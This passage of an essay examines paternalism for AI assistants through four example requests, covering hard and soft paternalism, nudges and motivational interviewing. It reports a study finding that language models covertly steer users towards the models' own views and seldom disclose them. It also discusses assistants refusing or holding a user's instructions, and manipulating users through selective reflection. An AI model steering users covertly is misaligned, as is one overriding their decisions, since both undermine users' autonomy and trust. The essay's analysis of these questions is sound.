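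Conly and Arneson therefore judge mistakes by different standards. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes paternalism that corrects people by a standard within their own outlook, which may include their ideal self, from paternalism that applies a wholly external standard. Conly's standard is internal, and in that respect close to the idea of a considered wish. Arneson allows that a person's own aims may be worthless, and appeals to what is actually good for them. An assistant that followed Arneson might override even a considered wish.

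### Are biased choices voluntary?

Feinberg counts defective reasoning among the things that make a choice less than voluntary, and psychologists have found defects in nearly everyone's reasoning. One could argue that biased choices are therefore not voluntary, so a soft paternalist may interfere with them and Conly's hard paternalism is unnecessary.

The argument proves too much, because if ordinary bias makes a choice involuntary, hardly any choice is voluntary and the soft view protects nobody's freedom. Medical ethics guards against the same problem by requiring any account of capacity to count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time. The Stanford entry on capacity gives the example that most people are bad at predicting how they will feel in future, so a test that required accurate predictions would disqualify them. Bias also comes in degrees, and an average tendency found in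 experiments doesn't show that bias produced a particular request, or that the person would have chosen differently without it. Conly's argument is cleaner because she can grant that a biased choice is voluntary and still hold that it may be overridden.

Conly still has to show that outsiders can do better, which the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman deny in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). They were writing about milder policies than hers, such as taxes on unhealthy food, but their objection applies at least as strongly to bans. To correct a bias, the outsider must first know what the person truly prefers. Someone who plans on Monday to save and then spends the money on Friday has two inconsistent preferences, and the inconsistency doesn't show that Monday's is the true one. The outsider must also know how strong the bias is in this person, what the person already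 does to control it, and whether removing it would leave another bias unchecked.

The assistant may know too little about the saver to judge the choice. It sees someone putting "everything" into one company, but that may be only money set aside to gamble with, while a pension sits safely elsewhere. Or the saver may be overconfident about this company and also too frightened of shares in general, so that correcting only the overconfidence would leave the money in cash for thirty years. Of the factors Feinberg lists for judging whether a risk is reasonable, an outsider can often estimate the chance and size of the loss, the chance of success, and whether a safer route leads to the same goal. It is harder for an outsider to judge how much the goal is worth to the person, which Feinberg calls "the intimately personal factor". Thaddeus Pope, a legal scholar who sets out seven conditions for hard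 paternalism, counts the claim that people are the best judges of their own good among the four strongest objections to it.

The objection is weaker against an assistant than against a legislature, because a legislature has to write one rule for millions of people, while an assistant can ask a user about their circumstances, such as whether they have a pension. It is also weaker when the loss would spoil almost any plan of life, since we can guess that someone would rather not be destitute without knowing their exact preferences. But the problem of identifying true preferences remains, and it affects the soft view too, because treating calm thought as the measure of what someone really wants already favors what they want when calm over what they want at other times.

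### Arguing for a better choice

A professional who doubts a client's choice has options between simply informing the client and overruling them. Ezekiel Emanuel and Linda Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) describes the range. In the *paternalistic* model, the doctor decides what is best and steers the patient towards it. In the *informative* model, the doctor supplies facts, the patient supplies values, and the doctor carries out the patient's decision. In the *interpretive* model, the patient's values are unclear or in conflict, and the doctor helps the patient work out what they are. In the *deliberative* model, the doctor acts like a teacher or friend, discusses which health-related values are worth pursuing, and recommends a course of action. The doctor may try to persuade the patient but not coerce them.

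The Emanuels prefer the deliberative model in most circumstances. They argue that autonomy includes the ability to reconsider one's values, and that a doctor who only recites options doesn't help with that. On this model, the doctor argues against a bad choice and then treats the patient as the patient decides. Mill would permit this, but the Emanuels make it part of the doctor's job.

They also discuss three objections to the deliberative model. Doctors have no special insight into how much health should matter compared with other goods, patients may have come for treatment and not to discuss their values, and persuasion can turn into pressure. All three apply to assistants too. Scale adds a further problem, because a patient who dislikes one doctor's outlook can look for another doctor, whereas one assistant may argue for the same outlook with millions of people. The deliberative model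 therefore suits an assistant best when the assistant argues from aims the user has already expressed, and stops once the user has heard the argument and rejected it.

### What each version does with the four requests

Neither version changes the answer on the bug fix, since the sliding scale requires almost nothing for a reversible change and the fix doesn't threaten a grave loss. If the fix would permanently delete the only copy of a customer database, the assistant would ask first under both versions.

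For the midnight email, a soft paternalist assistant asks one question before sending, because the employee is angry and the message can't be recalled. If the answer shows that the employee has thought about the consequences, the assistant sends the email. If the employee only responds with more anger, the assistant says it will hold the draft until morning, and the employee can still send it themselves. A hard paternalist assistant may also argue with a calm employee, for instance one with no savings and no other job. But it should rarely do more than argue, because losing a job is seldom a disaster on the scale that Culver and Gert had in mind, and the assistant doesn't know what another month under that manager would be like.

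The request about the sister gives the assistant no action to delay. A soft paternalist would look for signs of pressure, since a controlling partner may want the break, and could ask whose idea it was. A hard paternalist might argue for keeping some contact because family ties are generally good for people. The knowledge objection is strongest here, because the assistant can't rule out that the sister is dangerous. If the user has said that they miss her, a deliberative assistant could still question whether the break has to be permanent.

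The two versions differ most in the savings case. A soft paternalist assistant checks that the saver understands the risk, and may suggest waiting a day if the saver seems carried away by excitement. It can check even though the saver said "no warnings", because that instruction may have come from the same excitement. If the saver is calm and informed, or still wants the shares the next day, the assistant buys them. A hard paternalist assistant would keep resisting, perhaps by offering to invest a tenth of the money, and might eventually decline.

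Declining the order is hard to defend under Conly's conditions. She was defending laws, which are difficult to escape, while a saver whose assistant refuses can place the order in another app within minutes. The refusal then fails her second condition, because it doesn't prevent the purchase. It may even do harm if the saver moves to a service that would never have mentioned the auditor's resignation. Declining makes more sense where the assistant controls the only quick route to the money and the delay gives the saver time to reconsider, but a hold would provide the same delay and leave the saver the final say.

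## Third position: arrange the choice and leave it open

An assistant that holds an email overnight steps in after the user has chosen. A gentler approach is to change how the options are presented before the user chooses, without removing any. Its best-known version is libertarian paternalism, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2003 and popularized in their book *Nudge* (2008).

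### The cafeteria argument

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, imagine a company cafeteria director who notices that the order of the food affects what people take. The director could arrange the food to make customers better off, at random, or to make them as fat as possible. Anti-paternalists would rather give customers what they would choose on their own, but if customers' choices depend on the order, there may be no independent choice to copy. The food has to go in some order, so the director may as well pick a helpful one.

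The main evidence for this position comes from pensions. When employees had to fill in a form to join a company savings plan, 49% joined at first, compared with 86% when the company enrolled everyone who didn't object. Requiring employees to answer yes or no gives a result in between, but that requirement isn't neutral either, since many people would rather not decide.

Thaler and Sunstein use "paternalism" for any attempt to influence people's choices for their own good. A default that anyone can decline in a second would hardly count as paternalism on the usual, narrower definition. They use "libertarian" to mean that declining must stay easy.

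The argument is also a problem for followers of Mill, who would state the facts and leave the decision to the user. Sunstein and Thaler point out in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) that patients are far more likely to accept an operation if they hear that 90% of patients are alive after five years than if they hear that 10% are dead. The wording affects doctors too. An assistant that tells a saver about the risk of a single company failing has to choose between giving the chance that it fails and the chance that it survives.

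Sunstein and Thaler admit that the line between their view and ordinary paternalism is blurred. Even a seat belt law leaves a choice to drivers who are willing to pay the fine, and as the fine approaches zero, the law approaches libertarianism. The distinction depends on how hard it is to refuse. The angry employee can get past a second button with one tap, and can write a required explanation in a few minutes. An overnight hold with no way round it forces the employee to wait a night, so it falls outside the position.

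### Defaults, order, previews and waiting periods

In conversation, an assistant can use much the same techniques as a cafeteria. It can preset the time an email goes out, put one option before another, show a preview before sending anything, or build in a cooling-off period. Since 1972, a US rule has given people who buy from door-to-door sellers three days to cancel. Sunstein and Thaler think such periods make most sense for decisions that people make rarely and in a heated state. Resigning at midnight meets both conditions, and putting all one's savings into one company may too, but an ordinary bug fix meets neither.

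The pause can also come after the decision. American law gives workers who are asked to waive age-discrimination claims on leaving a job at least 21 days to consider the agreement, and seven days after signing to revoke it. Similarly, when a user says "send it," an assistant could accept the instruction immediately but hold the email for ten minutes so the user can cancel.

A default settles something the user has left open, and an instruction to send an email leaves little open. An assistant that quietly changes "send it now" to "scheduled for 8 a.m." has overridden that instruction, even if the user can change it back. The assistant can offer the morning as an option, or preselect it when the user has said nothing about timing.

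Presets strongly influence choices, partly because people put off changing them and partly because people read them as advice about what sensible people do. The second reason applies especially to assistants, which people often consult for advice. Inertia also makes small design differences matter. "Goes at eight unless you cancel" and "stays a draft until you confirm" both delay the email by a night, but if the employee oversleeps, only the first sends the resignation.

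Thaler and Sunstein suggest three ways to pick a default when no one can directly measure what is good for people: use what most people would choose if they had to decide explicitly, make everyone decide, or use the default that the fewest people opt out of. The first fails if what most people would choose depends on the default. With the last, a planner can mistake inertia for approval, as with the employee who overslept.

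### Nudges, boosts and sludge

A nudge, in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's financial incentives. A preset time is a nudge, and so is a text message reminding a patient to take a pill.

*Nudging and Boosting* (2017), by Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff, contrasts nudges with boosts. A boost builds a skill that people can use later without help. For example, people interpret medical test results better once they learn to turn percentages into counts, such as how many of 1,000 patients with a positive result are ill. An assistant could teach the saver to ask what a 90% fall would do to their retirement, a question they could also ask about the next tip. A boost takes time and some interest from the user, so it suits the programmer on a quiet afternoon better than the employee at midnight.

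Sludge is friction that benefits the designer and harms the user. Thaler's example in *Nudge, Not Sludge* (2018) is a newspaper that sold trial subscriptions online but made readers telephone to cancel. An "Are you sure?" screen may protect a saver who is about to buy a risky share, but the same screen is sludge when it mainly protects the broker, as when the saver is moving their account to a rival. One way to tell helpful friction from sludge is to check whether the company also adds friction where doing so loses it money, such as before a customer buys its most expensive plan.

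### Large help for some, small cost for the rest

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a related test under the name "asymmetric paternalism". A good measure greatly helps people who would otherwise make a mistake and costs everyone else little. Let *p* be the share of people who would make the mistake, *B* the benefit to each of them, *C* the cost to each of the others, *I* the cost of running the measure and ΔΠ the change in firms' profits. The measure is worthwhile if

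*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C* − *I* + ΔΠ > 0.

This is close to the earlier inequality for misses and false alarms, but Camerer and colleagues also prefer measures where *C* is nearly zero. People can agree on those measures even if they disagree about how often others make mistakes, and so about *p*.

Suppose again that 1,000 people dictate angry resignations and 900 of them mean it. A preview that takes two seconds to dismiss delays those 900 people by half an hour in total, while an eight-hour hold delays them by 7,200 hours. The preview passes the test even if it stops only a few of the other 100 from resigning, but the hold has to stop a great many. This assumes that people read the preview, and someone who sees it forty times a day may not.

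### Control over one's own deliberation

Some critics accept that nudges leave people free to choose and object to them anyway. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes a 2010 essay by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch. They distinguish freedom, which concerns the options a person has, from autonomy, which is control over one's own evaluations and deliberation. A default hardly affects freedom, but it can reduce autonomy by pushing someone towards an option without giving them a reason.

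Hausman and Welch imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine still decides to wear it, but the government has partly made the viewer's choice for them. In a passage quoted by Gingerich (2015), Hausman and Welch write that insofar as nudges undermine people's control in this way, they are "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion".

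They don't condemn all nudges. Where some influence is unavoidable, they think it must be permissible, although deliberately shaping a choice still imposes one person's will on another. They also object less to cooling-off periods, which counteract a weakness in people's decisions without favouring any option. By this standard, a neutral waiting period is less objectionable than a preset "send at 8 a.m.", even though the preset is easier to override.

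In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) observes that the mechanisms behind nudges typically "work better in the dark". For example, people buying a car will add an expensive radio that they would never pay for the next day. Once someone points this out, they try to be more consistent, which suggests that they had been following a rule they don't accept. Bovens therefore requires that a watchful person be able, in principle, to detect any nudge.

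*Transparency and nudging* uses Bovens's distinction between types and tokens to explain two ways of making nudges visible. An organisation can disclose in general that it uses nudges, or it can reveal each one at the moment of choice. Revealing each one is awkward on a cafeteria shelf but easy in a conversation, where the assistant can write, "I've suggested the morning because it's late and this can't be recalled. Tap here to send it now." A nudge can still work when people know about it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues told people about a default in a form on end-of-life care, and the default still influenced their answers. *Transparency and nudging* cautions, however, that weaknesses in the methods of such studies limit the conclusions they can support.

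### Better off by whose judgement?

Thaler and Sunstein say they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) compares a good nudge to a satnav, which helps drivers reach a destination they have chosen. He divides nudges into three groups. In the first, people already know what they want, like a heart patient who wants to take his pills but forgets. In the second, they struggle with self-control and welcome help, like a smoker who wishes he could quit.

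The third group is harder. Thomas is unsure about an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Either way, he is content afterwards and approves of the nudge he got. Sunstein accepts that someone must then ask directly which outcome is better for Thomas, though Thomas's judgement still rules out nudges he would dislike afterwards.

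In reply, Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, doubts that even Thomas's contentment would last. Shortly before surgery, he might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. If his judgement depends on the context, it can't be used to choose the context. Sugden also rejects the idea that each person has a stable set of true preferences hidden beneath their biases. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, similarly argues that such "purified" preferences conflict with what behavioural economists have themselves found.

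This is also a problem for the idea of a considered wish, which assumes that reflection would lead a person to one answer. That may be true of the saver, who presumably wants to avoid poverty in any mood. It is less likely for the user who cut off their sister, who might reach one conclusion after a conversation about loyalty and another after a conversation about self-respect.

Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people want help with self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, and 70% said yes. Sugden replies that the question set a low bar for saying yes and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. Even someone who wants help in general may not want it with a particular decision. Bovens describes people who are confident they won't regret a choice that most people like them regret, and who may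 be right. An employee who resigns at midnight could be one of them.

### Steering that nobody else can see

Everyone in a cafeteria passes the same shelves, so a customer or a journalist can notice where the cakes are. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, argued in *"Hypernudge"* (2017) that systems built on large amounts of personal data differ because they continually adjust the choices they show each person. Nobody else sees the same arrangement. *Power to Nudge* examines the related objection that inconspicuous nudges give governments power that citizens can't control. An assistant can tailor choices to an individual more than most websites can, since it writes every sentence for one reader.

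*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, November 2026) found that language models steer people towards the models' own opinions. The researchers gave six models 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and trust in AI. They first established each model's position by making it pick a side six times per question. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, discuss the question as a hypothetical, or advise a user facing the decision. In the last two cases, the user leaned towards one side, and the researchers tested leanings in both directions.

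Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for the side the tested model had picked. Suppose the tested model's reply scores +3 when the user leans toward that side and −1 when the user leans the other way. The average, +1, measures how much the replies favor the model's own side overall, and half the difference, 2, measures how much they shift toward the user's side.

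When asked to argue for a side, all six models complied almost completely, averaging 3.87 out of 4, and their own positions barely showed. In discussion and advice, they followed the user less and leaned more towards their own side. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen still mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 pushed its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. Every model pushed its own view more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy.

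The hypothetical discussions reveal the most about friction. Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when it conflicted with the model's, and 16% of the time when it matched. Whether users disagree with the model has no obvious connection with whether they have thought the matter through. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed this in 42% of its critical replies and Muse Glimmer in none.

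Pradhan and colleagues found signals that revealed the model's side in the three models they could examine internally. Ministral followed the user's political lean almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier could identify Ministral's own side from those signals with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. When they pushed the corresponding signals in Qwen the other way, its average score in hypothetical discussions went from +1.29 to −1.76.

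A model's "position" here means only what it picks when it has to choose. The researchers used one English template for each kind of request and relied on AI judges that they had not checked against human ratings. They didn't measure whether any users changed their minds. They take no stand on whether a model should follow users or press its own view, but they want it to disclose when its position is shaping its advice. Disclosure would let users see the influence, though the researchers cite evidence that disclosure may not reduce it.

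### How much nudges change

*The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 400 results from about 200 publications. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who received the nudge would do better on the target behaviour than a random person who didn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect. Defaults and other changes to the structure of a choice worked better than information or reminders.

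That average is probably much too high, because successful trials are more likely to be published. When Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this bias in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, the estimate fell to 0.04, which is barely distinguishable from zero. They also found that results varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't.

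*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids the problem by using the records of two large American "nudge units", teams that run trials with government agencies. The records cover 126 trials, including unpublished ones, with 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

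These results are compatible with the large effect of automatic pension enrolment. The government trials mostly tested the wording and design of letters, emails and other messages, which are easy to ignore, whereas a pension default takes effect if people do nothing. An assistant's remark is more like these messages. A nudge that changes the behaviour of one person in seventy is worth having if it takes almost no effort, but it would not prevent most misses.

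### Arranging the four requests

For the midnight email, the assistant shows a preview with the full list of recipients and puts "send now" beside "send at 8 a.m." It explains why it is offering the later time. If the employee taps "send now", it sends the email, perhaps with ten minutes to cancel. Unlike a soft paternalist, it doesn't make the employee show that they have thought about the consequences.

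The programmer gets the fix they asked for first, with the alternative below it, because whatever comes first looks like the recommendation. In one example from the advice study, Qwen had picked a software tool called REST. It argued well for a rival tool when asked to, but argued for REST when a user who leaned towards the rival asked for help deciding. An assistant that prefers the second fix should therefore say so, so that the programmer can discount the preference. It could also add a boost by including a sentence on how to recognise the same fault next time.

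This position helps least in the case of the sister. The assistant has no action to preset, and it can't avoid framing the choice because it has to begin with either the hurt the user describes or the relationship they may lose. Like Thomas, the user may be content with whichever conclusion the framing suggests. The models also pushed their own views hardest on moral questions. The assistant can at least make the arrangement visible by letting the user choose whether to go through their reasons for the break or consider how the sister might see it.

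Thaler and Sunstein describe an experiment by Benartzi and Thaler that an assistant could adapt for the saver. Employees saw the range of retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios, one of which was their own. Only 20% preferred their own to the one based on their colleagues' median choices. An assistant could show the saver two such ranges, one for the single company and one for a broad fund, before revealing which is which. Even this may go against the saver's "No warnings", so the assistant should offer the comparison in a line that the saver can skip.

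The assistant may also mention a smaller purchase, but it shouldn't preselect one, because the saver already said "everything". If the saver skips the charts and confirms, the assistant buys the shares. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, argues that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, though he would consider mandates and bans where the evidence of harm is very strong. A nudge is weak protection against a ruinous loss, and anyone who wants to be sure of preventing one needs the hard paternalist's methods.

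## Fourth position: draw out the person's own reasons

Under the fourth position, the assistant asks questions that bring out the user's own reasons for pausing, rather than supplying a preset button or a chart of retirement incomes. The idea is that people act more readily on reasons they have stated themselves than on reasons someone gives them.

The method is motivational interviewing, which the American psychologist William Miller first described in 1983 and later developed with Stephen Rollnick. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) traces it to a surprising result. Miller had trained nine counsellors to treat problem drinkers with behaviour therapy, and three supervisors ranked the counsellors by how much empathy they showed. The rankings accounted for two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later, far more than the choice of treatment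 did.

### Why arguing can backfire

Miller and Rollnick designed the method for "the common problem of ambivalence about change", a phrase quoted at the start of a chapter in SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government manual. An ambivalent smoker wants to quit and also wants to smoke. Someone who tries to help usually feels an urge to put the smoker right by listing the dangers and proposing a plan. Miller and Rollnick call this urge the *righting reflex*.

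The trouble is that the smoker already knows both sides. When the helper argues for quitting, the smoker supplies the case for smoking, and *From concepts to treatment*, a dialogue between a laboratory researcher and an addiction clinician, warns that voicing this case reinforces the habit. Practitioners therefore try to draw out *change talk*, meaning statements in favour of changing. They respond respectfully to *sustain talk*, meaning statements in favour of carrying on, but don't argue with it or encourage it. They rely on four skills:

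- *Open questions* invite more than a yes or no, as in "What worries you about your smoking?"
- *Affirmations* recognise a strength or an effort. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a paper on veterinary practice, warns against letting them become flattery or patronising praise, which is a real risk for an assistant prone to sycophancy.
- *Reflections* restate what the person said, often with a guess at what they meant. *Motivational Interviewing: Moving from Why to How with Autonomy Support* compares this to testing a hypothesis. Even a wrong guess can help, because people clarify their thoughts when they correct it.
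- *Summaries* collect several of the person's statements and let them add anything missing.

Before giving advice, practitioners also find out what the person already knows, then ask whether they would like to hear more. Afterwards, they ask what the person makes of the advice.

A counsellor first draws out the person's reasons for and against change, then strengthens the reasons for change, and only then discusses next steps. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into simulated smokers for testing counselling chatbots. The simulated smoker refuses to discuss next steps until its recent change talk sufficiently outweighs its sustain talk, and it ends the conversation if the counsellor keeps pressing for a commitment too early.

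### Two ways to handle the midnight email

Suppose the employee has dictated the resignation email and said "send it". A confrontational assistant replies, "If you send this tonight, you'll lose your reference and regret it in the morning." The employee can dispute this prediction: "I don't need a reference from someone who humiliated me in front of the whole team." The assistant answers, "You're too angry to think straight." The argument is now about the employee's judgment instead of the job, and the employee defends that too: "I've never thought straighter. Send it." The assistant has drawn out two arguments for sending the email and none for waiting.

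An assistant using motivational interviewing might start with "I can send it now. What do you want to happen once your manager has read it?" The offer makes clear that the employee decides, and the open question shifts attention to the result. The employee says, "I want an apology. And I want out, though I've got nothing lined up." The employee has now raised a reason for caution, which is that they have no other job to go to.

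The assistant reflects both halves: "You've had enough of this manager, and leaving without another job worries you." The worry is a guess that the employee can correct. The employee confirms it: "I've got about two months' rent." The assistant asks permission before adding a fact: "There's something about your bonus that may matter here. Do you want to hear it?" The employee says yes, and the assistant explains that the bonus is due on Friday and goes only to people who haven't resigned. The assistant then summarises: "So you want an apology and you want to leave, you have two months' rent, and the bonus comes on Friday. What should I do with the email?" If the answer is still "send it", the assistant sends it.

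Real employees won't always be this forthcoming. If the employee answers the first question with "just send it", the interview ends after only one question.

### Confrontation and later drinking

*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) tested a similar contrast with real clients. It randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up in a confrontational style, the same check-up in a client-centred style, or a waiting list. The same counsellors used both styles. According to Miller and Rose, clients in the client-centred group voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance.

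However, the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. Across the trial, clients cut their drinking by 57% within six weeks and were still drinking less a year later. The result that favours the method is a correlation of 0.65 between how much a counsellor confronted a client and how much that client drank a year later. Confrontation could therefore account for about 42% of the variation in drinking.

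This evidence is weaker than it looks. It comes from a few dozen people, and of the behaviours the researchers coded, only confrontation predicted drinking. Counsellors may also have confronted some clients more because those clients were harder to help. The randomised comparison of the two styles avoids that problem. It found no difference, but a trial this small could have missed one.

The evidence on how the method works is also uneven. In the recordings from this trial, clients who resisted more went on to drink more, up to two years later, but the amount of change talk didn't predict drinking. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein later analysed tapes from another trial and found that the strength of people's commitment did predict whether they changed. "I'm going to stop" is a better predictor than "I'd like to stop", especially near the end of a session. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development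 Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* also cites evidence that people reduce risky behaviour more when change talk makes up a larger share of what they say. For an assistant, the advice not to provoke a defence has somewhat better support than the advice to collect as many reasons as possible.

### How well the method works

An early summary, *Motivational interviewing* (Hettema, Steele and Miller, 2005), combined 72 trials and found an average short-term effect of 0.77 standard deviations, which fell to 0.30 at follow-ups of up to a year. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues, 2010) points out that one extreme study, with an effect of 3.4, may have inflated the overall figure. Its own analysis of 119 studies found an average effect of 0.28 against weak comparisons, such as a waiting list or a leaflet, and 0.09 against specific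 treatments, which was not distinguishable from zero.

*Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023), a review by the medical evidence group Cochrane, covers 93 studies with 22,776 people. The table gives the effects on substance use in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour motivational interviewing, and an asterisk marks those that differ reliably from zero.

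| Compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48* | 0.20* | 0.12* | 0.12 |
| Usual treatment | −0.14* | 0.07 | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Assessment and feedback | no data | 0.09 | 0.24* | 0.24* |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

With an effect size of 0.12, someone who had the counselling would do better than someone who didn't about 53% of the time. Cochrane has moderate confidence at best in these numbers, and judged 69 of the studies at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

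If motivational interviewing works as well as other treatments in less time, that still counts in its favour. In seven comparisons from an earlier review, described by Lundahl and colleagues, it did about as well as the alternatives with roughly three fewer hours of treatment. In Project MATCH, a trial with 1,726 clients, four sessions of a version that adds feedback from an assessment worked about as well as twelve sessions of either of two other therapies, through three years of follow-up.

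Supporters also blame weak results on poor delivery. Miller's list of reviews, *Systematic and Meta-Analyses of Research on Motivational Interviewing* (2026), notes that many trials barely document whether counsellors followed the method. Poor delivery could therefore hide a real benefit. However, one review on the list, by Beck and colleagues (2023), found that the method's effects in brief health consultations did not depend significantly on whether studies followed recommendations for checking delivery.

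This research mostly concerns habits such as drinking, smoking and diet, which people can reconsider every day, whereas a resignation or a share purchase happens once. The sessions Cochrane reviewed were face to face and lasted at least ten minutes, so the trials provide little evidence about the effect of a single question asked at midnight.

### Language models as counsellors

Language models can already reproduce the style. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on real clinical transcripts and found that they can match trained therapists in proficiency and exceed them in some respects. But the techniques differed in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025), where human counsellors talking about diet relied heavily on reflections and moved towards open questions, while a language model mixed reflections with affirmations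 and occasional summaries.

It is harder to show that the models help anyone change. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Toronto test of MIBot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions refined by clinicians. The researchers paid 106 smokers to talk to it, typically for about 19 minutes. The smokers rated themselves from 0 to 10 before the conversation, right after it and a week later.

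The smokers' average confidence that they could quit rose from 2.8 to 4.6, and was 4.5 a week later. The importance they gave to quitting rose by half a point, but their readiness to quit did not change significantly. An automated check rated 98% of MIBot's statements as consistent with the method, compared with 92% in a set of high-quality human sessions. The smokers gave MIBot 42 out of 50 for empathy, while nurses in another study averaged 46.

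The trial had no control group, so nobody knows how much confidence would have risen without MIBot. Ali and colleagues also selected people mostly for their low confidence, and people chosen for a low score tend to score higher the next time anyway. They used confidence as their main measure because it predicts quitting, but a week is too short to show whether people stayed off cigarettes.

He, Basar and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, randomly assigned smokers to a motivational or a confrontational chatbot and analysed the 229 who finished. Both chatbots chose from replies written by people. Participants rated the motivational chatbot higher for empathy, at 3.59 against 2.94 out of 5, and were more satisfied with it. But by the end, the two groups hardly differed in their intention to quit or their confidence that they could resist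 smoking. In an exploratory analysis, intention to quit rose more between the first and second sessions with the motivational chatbot. The participants were 21 years old and smoked five cigarettes a day on average, and the researchers measured everything immediately.

The pattern resembles the one in Miller's 1993 trial, in which people resisted the gentler style less but changed about as much with either style. The confrontational chatbot was also fairly mild. One of its users expected a lecture and was surprised not to get one.

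Follow-up is the main gap in this research. Only 5 of the 15 studies in *New Doc on the Block*, a review of AI systems that deliver the method, reported direct effects on behaviour. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* found that 5 of 33 studies checked whether effects lasted. Early gains can fade. Straight after talking to a chatbot, people awaiting eating disorder treatment in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* felt much more confident about changing, but they had lost much of that gain by the next measurement.

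*Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) followed users of Clare, a mental health chatbot that runs on a language model, for up to eight weeks, but had no control group. Veeva's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, a clinical trial database entry, describes a stronger test of a motivational interviewing chatbot, with 440 smokers, random assignment and six months of use. The trial has not yet reported results.

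### Who chose the direction?

In motivational interviewing, the counsellor usually has an outcome in mind and chooses questions and reflections that lead towards it. A client at a stop-smoking clinic knows what that outcome is, but the employee only asked an assistant to send an email, so any preference for waiting comes from the assistant, its developer or the operator that built the product. The same skills would also work to encourage someone to go ahead. A brokerage's assistant could ask the saver, "What would you do with the money if these shares tripled?" and then reflect back every hopeful answer.

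Miller and Rollnick reply that the method cannot work unless the change fits the person's own goals or values. Black and Helgason (2018) take this reply seriously but doubt that it is enough. In *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, they discuss whether health professionals should use the method to encourage dying patients to tell relatives how ill they are. If the theory is right, the method will persuade only patients who already favour telling their relatives. But reinforcing *any* statement might influence people, even if the statement doesn't reflect their deeper values. Many clients don't change, so the method can't make everyone do as the counsellor wishes, but some clients may still have been manipulated. To find out, someone would need to know the person's values before the conversation began.

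The employee's answer to the first question shows how easily this could happen. A model could accurately reflect it as "you want out" or as "you've got nothing lined up", and each points to a different decision. Selective reflection is harder to notice than a preset button because the words are the employee's own. It would also be harder to catch than a model criticising a user's position without disclosing its own view.

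### Staying neutral

When no option is clearly better for the person, many practitioners aim for neutrality, which they call *equipoise*. The counsellor explores the reasons on each side equally and reinforces neither, aiming only for a decision that fits the person's values. *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* separates these neutral conversations from persuasive ones, and suggests that a counsellor may give more direction when a patient asks for it.

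Black and Helgason's patients resemble the user who cut off their sister, since a patient may have a good reason, such as estrangement, not to tell a relative. A neutral assistant would ask that user what the break has made easier and what it has made harder, and give both answers equal weight. It would not respond to every sign of regret with "tell me more about missing her" while ignoring signs of relief.

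Neutral interviewing is hard. Black and Helgason compare it to walking a tightrope, and directional interviewing to crossing a stream on stepping stones, where a slip only wets the feet. Staying neutral may be especially hard for language models that steer users toward particular views on moral questions.

Exploring both sides equally can also favour one side in practice. Miller and Rose expect that doing so with an ambivalent person will tend to hold back change. Someone who has already cut off their sister would then be more likely to stay apart from her, and the employee who is thinking of resigning may be more likely to keep the job.

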